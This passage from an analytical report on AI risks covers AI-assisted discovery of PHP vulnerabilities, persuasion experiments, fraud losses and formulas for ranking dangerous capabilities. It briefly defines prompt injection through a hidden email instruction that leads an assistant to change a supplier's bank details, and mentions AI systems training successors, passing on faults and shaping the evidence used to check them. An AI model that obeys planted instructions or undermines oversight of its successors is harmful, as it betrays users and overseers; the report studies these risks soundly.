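Experts using AI therefore quickly found flaws that PHP's own developers had not found without it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the developers had many other duties and more obvious problems to fix, while Calif's researchers were paid to look for flaws. The researchers were also skilled, so the case doesn't show that an AI working alone equals an expert. Earlier in 2026 the foundation had helped to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and in its account it doesn't credit that scan with finding either flaw. Results may therefore depend heavily on the tool and the people directing it.

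AI also helps people produce a lot of worthless security reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation links the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research. Some of the duplicates were presumably correct, so these figures don't measure AI's accuracy. False leads are less of a burden to attackers than to maintainers, since an attacker can try an idea and move on if it fails.

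After finding a flaw, an intruder usually has to move through the rest of the network unnoticed and find something valuable there. The evidence that AI helps with these later stages comes mainly from investigations of real intrusions. Bosch (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*, reports that US officials believe intruders used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent breaches involving systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. If the officials are right, capable attackers already find AI useful against important targets. But the report doesn't establish how much the AI added to the attackers' own skill, and they might have broken in without it.

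At the end of 2026, AI under expert direction is probably at least as good as skilled people at finding flaws in source code. The evidence is weaker that it is as good at carrying out a complete intrusion into a well-defended network. A trial in which AI systems and professional testers attack the same unfamiliar networks would provide much stronger evidence than reports of breaches.

### When the AI is the target or makes the mistake

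An outsider can attack an AI system by stealing it, corrupting its training data, or giving it deceptive input while it is in use. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for a company's AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details. If the assistant follows the instruction, the attacker has used its access without breaking into the company's systems. This is called *prompt injection*.

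A more capable model may recognise more tricks, but its owner is also likely to give it more access, so each successful trick does more damage. To compare AI agents with people, researchers could send the same deceptive messages to agents and office workers and count how often each group obeyed. They would still need to weight the results by what each is allowed to do. An AI assistant that handles all of a company's payments and falls for one trick in a thousand is a bigger problem than a clerk who falls for one in fifty.

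Avoiding accidental errors in critical systems requires reliability far above METR's 80% standard. An AI that made 10,000 routine decisions a day and got 99.99% of them right would make about one mistake a day, while a human team that got 99.9% right would make ten. The AI could still be more dangerous if the company dismissed the people who used to catch mistakes.

Another danger is that utilities using the same AI model can all fail at once, whereas human operators seldom all make the same mistake on the same day. If 50 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is less than one in 5,000. If all 50 use the same model and any failure comes from a fault in that model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in both cases,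 but only the shared fault could plausibly black out a country.

Military systems, which LEAP's panellists named next, can cause harm by any of the three routes. A commander can use an AI to attack, an enemy can deceive it, or it can misidentify a target. Two people who both say they are worried about military AI may therefore have quite different capabilities in mind.

### What the panels expect

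The Delphi panel judged three economic sectors most exposed to AI risks, for different reasons. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered the information sector extremely vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, and national security extremely vulnerable to dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks. Finance scored highly for fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care scored 4 out of 5 for over-reliance on AI and unsafe use.

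One panellist said that the most vulnerable sectors were those where AI is "deeply embedded in critical decision-making". That fits the idea that the timing of two of the three routes depends on when sectors adopt AI. It also means the ranking will go out of date. Agriculture and manufacturing scored low partly because they used little AI in late 2025, and their scores should rise as they use more.

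The Delphi panel's sector ranking uses a weighted average across all 24 risks, so it reflects general exposure to AI's problems and is a poor guide to where the worst disaster would happen. An electricity company faces little risk from biased decisions or chatbots that invent facts, so its average would be low even if one cyberattack could cut off a city's power. The ranking is therefore compatible with LEAP's emphasis on infrastructure, since LEAP asked what would cause a single large event.

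The Delphi panel considered companies that supply computing power and cloud services only minimally vulnerable to most risks. The exceptions included cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems. These exceptions matter despite the low average vulnerability, because thousands of other organisations may depend on a single provider.

LEAP also asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what would happen if losses kept growing at the same rate, about 27% a year.

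| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress (median expert) | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress (median expert) | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth continues at the 2022–2025 rate (calculated) | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

The institute emphasises that the experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. But even their forecast under rapid progress is below the recent trend. They gave only a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion, barely above that trend. Growth may well slow as banks and police respond, though the same panel has already been too cautious about AI itself. The figures are also a poor guide to hacking in particular, since many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive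 the losses.

Forecasters have been less worried about attacks that shut something down. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters whether a state would use AI in a cyberattack that disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, especially since the criteria were strict. They excluded attacks by criminals, data theft, and shutdowns that defenders ordered as a precaution. The low forecast is therefore consistent with a great deal of spying, which is much more common than sabotage.

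### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The LEAP panellists who forecast high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system, including old ones that nobody maintains. A published fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and in the meantime attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Habits also change slowly, so a company that can buy better software in a month may need years to stop its staff from trusting a convincing caller.

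AI may help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use the same tools earlier and with better information. They have permission to test their own systems, and they can sometimes use powerful models that developers keep from the public. One fix can also protect everyone who installs it from every attacker who knows about the flaw. If AI can find most of the serious flaws in a widely used program, the program may eventually become much harder to attack than before.

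The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine take a position between the two. They published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) in June. The accompanying news release, *AI Will Elevate Near Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), says that AI raises the danger in the near term but can strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination. This order of events is plausible because attackers can benefit from a newly found flaw at once, while better software takes years to write and install. The need for investment is the weak point, because the people who maintain important software are often not the people who profit from it.

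Much of the dispute is about whether finding flaws or fixing them takes longer. Giving AI to defenders helps a great deal if finding flaws takes longer. But if fixing them does, more discoveries mainly add to the maintainers' backlog, while an attacker can use each one immediately.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case, which the press called PHP2Shell, is evidence that AI can help defenders find flaws first. OpenAI said that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, but the foundation's dates mostly support it. Maintainers had reports of a working attack more than two months before the first known attempt to use one.

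The repair went much less well. PHP's developers had been trying to fix the memory fault since 2024, but every solution had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on which drawback to accept. Few people understood that part of the code well enough to help. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". After Calif's report, the fix became the top priority, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock, but it still took 71 days.

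AI helps the PHP security team check reports and group those with the same cause, but the PHP Foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, describes "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors" with limited time. AI has evidently sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities in PHP far more than their repair.

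Part of the 71 days was spent sending the fix privately to the largest web hosts before attackers could learn of it. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. The project released the fixes the next day.

Someone tried to exploit PHP2Shell before it was disclosed. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon detected an attempt on 17 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

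Few of the attempts seem to have worked. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) Japanese banks went offline anyway, apparently as a precaution.

The first confirmed successes followed within a week. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group that broke into servers affiliated with the US government. The PHP flaws gave the group only partial control of the firewalls it attacked, so it combined them with a flaw in Linux. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers,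 Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls rather than 25 servers, and targets in four countries.

About 30 known break-ins is very few for software that runs most of the web, though others presumably went unnoticed or unreported. Counting break-ins also understates the damage, because one government network may matter more than thousands of small websites.

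Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, expected a wave of mass hacks and credits the private distribution of fixes with helping to prevent one. Whittaker also thinks the world "got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit. That difficulty seems at least as important as the fixes, and the next serious flaw may be easier to exploit. If the fixes had been the main protection, attackers should have succeeded against many of the outdated servers, but the early reports don't show that.

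This also bears on the question in Irei (2026), *PHP2Shell postmortem*, of whether the security industry overreacted. A small number of break-ins doesn't prove that it did, since the reaction may have kept the number low. A fairer test would compare unpatched servers that stayed online with similar servers that were patched or taken offline. If hardly any of the unprotected servers were breached, the banks probably didn't need to close.

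How somebody had an attack on 17 October remains unclear. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. If the details were stolen, maintainers should share them with fewer people, but secrecy offers little protection against independent discovery, and only a faster fix would have helped in that case. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because Calif and OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day and the security firm Wiz found another way to exploit it within two weeks. However, Calif's and OpenAI's finds were less separate than they look, since Calif was working under an OpenAI programme and may have used similar tools.

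On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that another seven critical flaws had been fixed, one of them caused by an incomplete repair in October.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First signs of the memory fault to a known way of exploiting it | About two years |
| Start of Calif's AI-assisted audit to a working attack | 12 days |
| Report of the working attack to public fix | 71 days |
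| First known attempt to public fix | 4 days |
| Public fix to report of a repair for the incomplete part | 29 days |

The case suggests that defenders have the advantage in finding flaws, but that repairs are slow enough to help attackers. Without AI, the flaws might have gone unused for years longer, so AI created the emergency as well as helping to contain it. Finding them was probably still worthwhile, because attackers are getting the same tools and somebody would sooner or later have found the flaws without telling PHP's developers.

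### Signs that the risk is rising or falling

The most common indicator is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. If that time shrinks across many flaws, attackers are getting faster. Attackers used a PHP flaw four days before it was disclosed, but one case doesn't show a trend. The indicator doesn't measure how quickly people install fixes.

A simple model combines the two. Let *s*(*t*) be the share of systems still without the fix *t* days after its release, and let *e* be the day on which attackers have a working attack. The average time for which a system is exposed is then

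*E* = ∫ₑ^∞ *s*(*t*) d*t*

where *s*(*t*) is 1 before the release. Suppose that half of the remaining systems install the fix every *h* days, so that *s*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*) afterwards. The table gives the average exposure for two values of *h*.

| Attackers are ready | *h* = 10 days | *h* = 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days after the fix | 3.6 days | 0.5 days |
| On the day of the fix | 14.4 days | 7.2 days |
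| 4 days before the fix | 18.4 days | 11.2 days |

Installing fixes twice as fast removes almost 90% of the exposure when attackers need 20 days, but only about 40% when they are four days ahead. So as attackers get faster, finding and repairing flaws before anyone else knows about them becomes more important relative to installing fixes quickly. The model understates exposure because some systems never receive a fix. Those systems stay exposed for as long as they are online, and they may account for most of the danger in old software.

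The number of flaws discovered is a bad indicator of risk, because a rise could mean either that software is getting more dangerous or that defenders are cleaning it up. Better indicators are how many serious flaws defenders report before any attack and how long the repairs take. PHP's maintainers have more reports to deal with but, by Whittaker's account, about the same number of contributors. If this becomes common across software projects, the near-term danger that the National Academies describe could last a long time.

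Reported losses provide a slower check. If the FBI's figure for 2026 is well above $27 billion, cybercrime is growing faster than its recent trend, though more victims reporting crimes could also raise the figure. A rise in attacks by people with little skill would be more worrying than another campaign by a state, because states could already hire experts.

The most useful measures of the risk from AI errors would be the number of serious failures per million decisions and the share of a sector that relies on the same model. Organisations could also test how long they can keep running with the AI switched off. If that time is falling at hospitals and power companies, the risk is rising even if the AI makes fewer mistakes every year.

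## Manipulation, false information and fraud

A criminal can steal a company's money by breaking into its payment system or by persuading an employee to send it. Persuasion does not require a software flaw, and AI can help with it in any language and at any hour.

*Persuasion* means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. It becomes *manipulation* when it bypasses their judgement, for example by exploiting panic or loneliness, so that they would probably object if they saw how it worked. *Deception* means deliberately making someone believe something false. Manipulation doesn't require deception, since a salesperson can exploit a customer's fear without lying. False information can also spread without deception, as when a chatbot states a falsehood that nobody intended.

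Experiments mostly measure persuasion, because changes of opinion are easy to record and researchers can't defraud their participants. The results therefore show how much AI can change people's minds, but not always whether it does so fairly.

Human performance here means changing minds as much as a skilled person does, at the same cost and scale. AI matched people on cost and scale long before it could match a skilled persuader. A program half as persuasive as a good canvasser may still have more influence if it can hold ten thousand conversations at once.

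### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison so far. It reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 online participants and 18,978 text conversations, run by a team mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

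Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

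| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the AI's lead extend about 1.5 points either way, so the AI clearly beat every group. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

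For the coaching, the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could easily be chance. (The last row compares them with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but the stakes were tiny compared with the firm's doorstep and street fundraising for the charity, which collected about £36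 per donor.

AI is also far cheaper than the canvassers. They were paid £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which costs well under £1 at the usual prices of commercial models. The canvassers' pay was generous, but the AI would still be cheaper if they earned a tenth as much.

Earlier research was more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that language models can match people at persuasion, but results varied widely between studies. About three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The model, the subject and the form of the conversation seem to matter together, but there were too few studies to separate their effects. A claim that AI is more persuasive than people should therefore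 specify all three.

### More claims, true or not

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

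This is good evidence that volume matters, since the researchers assigned participants to the slower AI at random. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show why more claims are more persuasive. People may add up the evidence, happen to find the one argument that suits them, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

Earlier experiments had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, for an average of nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much several changes added to the models' persuasiveness.

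| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

A *reward model* here is a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the person's mind. The researchers trained it on about 56,000 conversations. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older, far larger version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the biggest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from a determined group with a modest budget.

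The small benefit of tailoring contradicts the common fear that AI will win people over by exploiting their personal information. But the models received at most a participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and political party. These experiments can't show how persuasive a chatbot could be if it drew on a year of someone's private conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims in the 2025 experiments and found, more worryingly, that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model producing as many supporting claims as possible may run out of true ones. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

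Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Honesty therefore gains a campaign little in a single conversation, and the people who build and run the system have to do most of the checking.

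### Outside a paid survey

Most of the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI fades within months. One month after the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their own experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

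Sceptics argue that even the short-lived effects would be much smaller in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to take part in a political discussion, and few voters would spend 14 minutes on a stranger's message. Ben Tappin, who worked on both sets of experiments, has argued separately that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital campaigns, because messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. People also already hold firm views and trust those they know. The human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might still be more persuasive than the AI.

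Getting people's attention can matter more than persuading them skillfully. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 2% of them have a full conversation. An AI that moves those people by 12.9 points raises average agreement across the whole million by 0.26 points. Human persuaders who move them by 7.3 points raise it by 0.15. But if the human persuaders could get 4% to talk, they would raise it by 0.29, more than the AI does.

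But AI makes it affordable to contact many people personally. Those 20,000 conversations would take people almost 4,700 hours, and a campaign could use AI to repeat them every month. AI also doesn't always have to interrupt people to reach them, because hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Whoever controls a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. One panellist in the Delphi study of AI risks feared that companies or foreign states could use romantic chatbots to extract secrets from users and sway their views.

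Field evidence supports parts of both cases. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which canvassers' long doorstep conversations had lasting effects on attitudes, so personal contact can work outside a laboratory. They also cite research that found text messages had measurable effects on voters in elections. It suggests that messages between friends can be unusually effective, which supports the sceptics' point about trust. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, but this is evidence only that they expect the method to work.

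None of this evidence compares how well an AI and a skilled person persuade people who never agreed to take part in a study. A campaign could make that comparison by randomly assigning voters to hear from an AI, a human volunteer or no one, then surveying all three groups some months later. It would have to include everyone it tried to reach in the results, since the people who reply are probably the easiest to persuade.

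For now, the sceptics are probably right about a single wave of unsolicited messages, but their argument is weaker for chatbots that people consult every day. A labelling rule might not help much, because research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that marking messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

### Three information risks

The order of the Delphi panel's three information risks depends on the question.

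| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Experts who put it among their three main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | AI unintentionally produces or spreads falsehoods | 3.44, fifth of 24 | Outside the top five |
| Disinformation and influence | People deliberately use AI for propaganda, surveillance or censorship | Outside the top five | 22.1%, third |
| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised misinformation leaves people without a common set of facts | Outside the top five | 21.6%, joint fourth |

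With sensible protections, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5% and 10% for each of the three.

It seems strange that accidental falsehoods ranked as more severe than deliberate propaganda. This may be partly because of who answered. Only specialists rated severity (71 rated false information, 96 disinformation and 112 the loss of consensus reality), while the whole panel named its main concerns.

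The severity scale probably matters more. In the version MIT FutureTech published, "Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" counts as minor harm, the second of five levels. The breakdown of a country's democratic institutions is severe, and only a global collapse of democracy or something comparable is catastrophic. An expert could therefore expect AI propaganda to disrupt several elections, call it a main concern, and still give most of the points to a low severity level.

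The experts also didn't keep the categories separate. In comments that Saeri and colleagues published, one panellist justified a high rating for false information by pointing to scams, and another said that it keeps "fascist governments in power". Both examples involve mostly deliberate falsehoods, and scams have their own category. Some of the severity that the panel assigned to honest mistakes therefore reflects deliberate deception.

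The panellist who mentioned scams compared their worldwide cost with a "catastrophic $20B level". The study's threshold was $100 billion, which equals $20 billion a year for five years, so this expert was evidently adding up ordinary losses over the whole period, which the question's wording allowed.

Another panellist doubted that AI would make false beliefs much more common, arguing that people already get plenty of misinformation from sources such as television news, so the additional harm "actually has a ceiling". This is a fair point about the number of false beliefs, but it is less convincing for deliberate campaigns, which target particular beliefs at particular times.

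The ratings are better evidence that experts take all three risks seriously than that one is worse than another. AI Impacts' 2023 survey supports this reading, since false information and the manipulation of opinion were its top two concerns.

### Fraud

Fraud is easier to measure because victims lose money. It is also where the sceptics' case is weakest. A political campaign has to persuade many people and keep them persuaded until they vote, but a fraudster needs to deceive only a few, and only until they pay. A criminal who contacts a million people and takes $10,000 from each of 20 victims makes $200,000, even though the average person's behaviour has hardly changed.

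Fraudsters can also use a cloned voice to impersonate someone the victim already trusts, such as a daughter or manager. The persuasion experiments used only text between strangers, so they did not test how well this works, and their results may understate the danger.

Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave median forecasts for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which imply growth of about 14% and 22% a year. The difference between the two forecasts reflects only part of AI's contribution, because criminals would use AI in the slow scenario too.

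The FBI's total is based on complaints that people and companies choose to file, and largely on their own estimates of their losses. It covers much more than AI-assisted deception, including many frauds that need no AI and crimes such as ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Fake investments have accounted for the largest losses in recent years.

The FBI's $21 billion total leaves out victims who never file a complaint, perhaps because they are ashamed, think it pointless or haven't noticed the crime. It also leaves out most losses in other countries, distress, and the time people spend recovering. The FBI's ransomware figures have excluded lost business and the cost of repairs. The true cost of cybercrime is therefore higher than $21 billion, though nobody can calculate AI's share from this total.

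Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. If victims report 10% of their losses one year and 12% the next, reported losses rise by a fifth even if criminals steal the same amount. A shift of that size could account for most of one year's growth at the recent rate, but it would have to happen every year to explain the trend.

A better measure of AI's effect would record how each fraud worked. Banks could ask a random sample of victims whether they had spoken to a cloned voice or exchanged messages with a suspected bot. Investigators would need to check some of the answers, because victims often can't tell. Companies could also run controlled tests on consenting employees, sending some of them fraudulent requests written by AI and the rest requests written by experienced human testers. Counting how many in each group approve a payment would compare AI with human performance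 more usefully than measuring changes of opinion on a 100-point scale.

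## Combining arrival dates and risk ratings in one ranking

Experts give dates and risk ratings separately, so a single list of dangerous capabilities has to combine them. In an early attempt in February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies for two days to rate crimes that AI might make possible within about 15 years. They ranked deepfakes first, according to the university's announcement, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

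The UCL team described 20 crimes, which it counted as 18 after merging similar ones. Six small groups of participants sorted the crimes on four grids: harm to victims or society, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. Profit could mean money or, for a terrorist, causing fear. Each grid had one place at each extreme and most of its places in the middle, so no group could rate every crime as extremely dangerous. When rating harm, participants assumed that criminals could carry out the crime, which kept harm separate from likelihood.

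The team averaged the groups' answers, put the four scales into the same units and combined them:

score = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping, harm + profit)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two sums. Achievability and difficulty of stopping represent likelihood, while harm and profit represent impact. A crime therefore needs to be both likely and high-impact to rank highly.

This rule works reasonably well for ordinary crime but badly for rare disasters. If one crime scores 0.5 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and another scores 1 for both, the milder crime ranks higher, 1 against 0.5, no matter how high the other's impact score is. The grids also produce only relative scores, so they can't show whether even the top-ranked crime is a serious problem.

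Six crimes made the top group: audio and video impersonation, tailored phishing (messages that trick a particular person into giving up money or passwords), AI-written fake news, large-scale blackmail, attacks on AI-controlled systems, and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons. The first three are now familiar. Saeri and colleagues list deepfake fraud among the harms people already suffer daily. In *How AI is transforming crime*, Weinfass reports from a later UCL conference that AI is changing fraud, child sexual exploitation and radicalisation.

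Criminals needed only convincing text, sound or pictures for those three. Large-scale blackmail also requires a lot of personal data, and attacking a control system requires access to it. The participants recognised these obstacles and rated both crimes less achievable. They judged driverless vehicles less well, rating them highly achievable as weapons, though there is still no well-known case of a terrorist using one.

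They also put AI-driven cyberattacks only in the middle group, partly because they doubted that criminals could carry them out. The PHP attacks of 2026 suggest that this rating was too low. METR has also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 20 crimes did not include engineered diseases, an omission that no scoring method can correct.

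### Expected loss

The UCL team had to work with positions on a grid because nobody had given probabilities. With probabilities, a ranking can use a simpler formula:

*R* = P(*C*) · P(*H* | *C*) · *L*

P(*C*) is the chance that the capability arrives within the period, and P(*H* | *C*) is the chance that it then causes serious harm before the period ends. *L* is the average size of that harm. The product of these three terms, *R*, is the expected loss. Surveys of AI researchers can supply P(*C*), conditional forecasts can supply P(*H* | *C*), and severity ratings can help with *L*. Strictly, the estimates should include only the additional harm the capability causes.

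Few studies give all three numbers for the same capability, so the numbers in this example are invented. The example covers ten years and defines serious harm as at least $10 billion in damage, including a money value for deaths.

| Capability | Chance of arrival | Chance of serious harm if it arrives | Average harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating anyone by voice and video | 100% | 80% | $50 billion | $40 billion |
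| Breaking into well-defended power networks | 75% | 20% | $240 billion | $36 billion |
| Guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus | 50% | 5% | $1,200 billion | $30 billion |

Impersonation ranks first because it is already possible and almost certain to do damage, although the power-network and virus capabilities would each do far more damage if something went wrong. The arrival chances for those two come from the simplest kind of curve, which assumes a 50% chance of arrival within five years for the power-network capability and within ten for the virus capability.

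### Three changes to the example

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new expected losses in billions of dollars.

| Change | Impersonation | Power networks | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Virus capability expected three years earlier | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Only harms of at least $1 trillion count | 2 | 15 | 25 |
| Mitigation | 20 | 27 | 3 |

Moving the virus capability's 50% date from ten years away to seven raises its chance of arriving within ten years from 50% to 63%, which puts it above the power networks in the ranking. Three years is small compared with other recent corrections to AI forecasts. AI researchers were wrong by almost three decades about a famous mathematical problem, so a ranking based on their old dates could easily be in the wrong order.

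The formula needs more care when the arrival date is nearly certain. A capability that arrives at the end of 2030 and one that arrives at the end of 2033 both have a P(*C*) of 100%, but the first exists for six years before the end of 2036 and the second for three. P(*H* | *C*) therefore has to account for the extra three years of danger.

Raising the harm threshold to $1 trillion reverses the whole order. The table uses an assumed 0.1% chance of harm that large if impersonation is possible, and 1% for each of the other capabilities if it is possible. The assumed average harm in those cases is $2 trillion for impersonation and the power networks and $5 trillion for the virus. Impersonation has the lower chance because fraud does a great deal of damage but rarely a trillion dollars' worth. Two organisations could therefore agree on every probability and still publish opposite lists, if one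 ranks by all serious harm and the other only by catastrophes.

In the mitigation row, better checks at banks halve the chance of serious harm from impersonation, and better security cuts the chance for power networks by a quarter. Safeguards on AI models and genetic material remove nine tenths of the danger from the virus capability, roughly the share of AI's added risk that biosecurity experts thought such measures could remove. Power networks now rank first because they are the hardest to protect. The virus ranks last both before and after mitigation, but its safeguards prevent the largest loss, $27 billion, so they would be the best programme to fund if all three cost the same.

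### AI that does AI research

The formula doesn't work directly for AI that automates AI research. A better way of training models doesn't hurt anyone by itself, so the expected loss would seem to be close to zero. The main danger is that it brings other capabilities forward. If *A* stands for automated research, the added loss from its arrival is

Σ [P(*Cᵢ* | *A*) − P(*Cᵢ* | not *A*)] · P(*Hᵢ* | *Cᵢ*) · *Lᵢ*

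where the sum runs over all the other capabilities on the list. Multiplying it by P(*A*) gives the expected loss from automated research.

Suppose the original numbers in the example assume no automated research, and that its arrival would double the pace of progress from the start. The chance of arrival within ten years becomes 94% for the power-network capability and 75% for the virus capability. The expected loss becomes $45 billion for each, which raises their combined total by $24 billion, from $66 billion to $90 billion. Impersonation adds nothing to this increase because it has already arrived.

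That $24 billion is less than any of the three original scores, but it doesn't account for the shorter time to prepare. If governments and companies can't speed up their defences, each capability may also be more dangerous when it arrives. Raising both chances of serious harm by half brings the combined loss to $135 billion. Automated research then adds $69 billion, which puts it at the top of the list. If AI speeds up defensive work just as much, the added loss could be smaller than $24 billion. The ranking of automated research therefore depends less on how fast AI improves than on whether defences improve with it.

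The sum also leaves out a more direct danger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and says this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Such an AI would have an unusual opportunity to pass on its faults, and might also produce much of the evidence people use to check for them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

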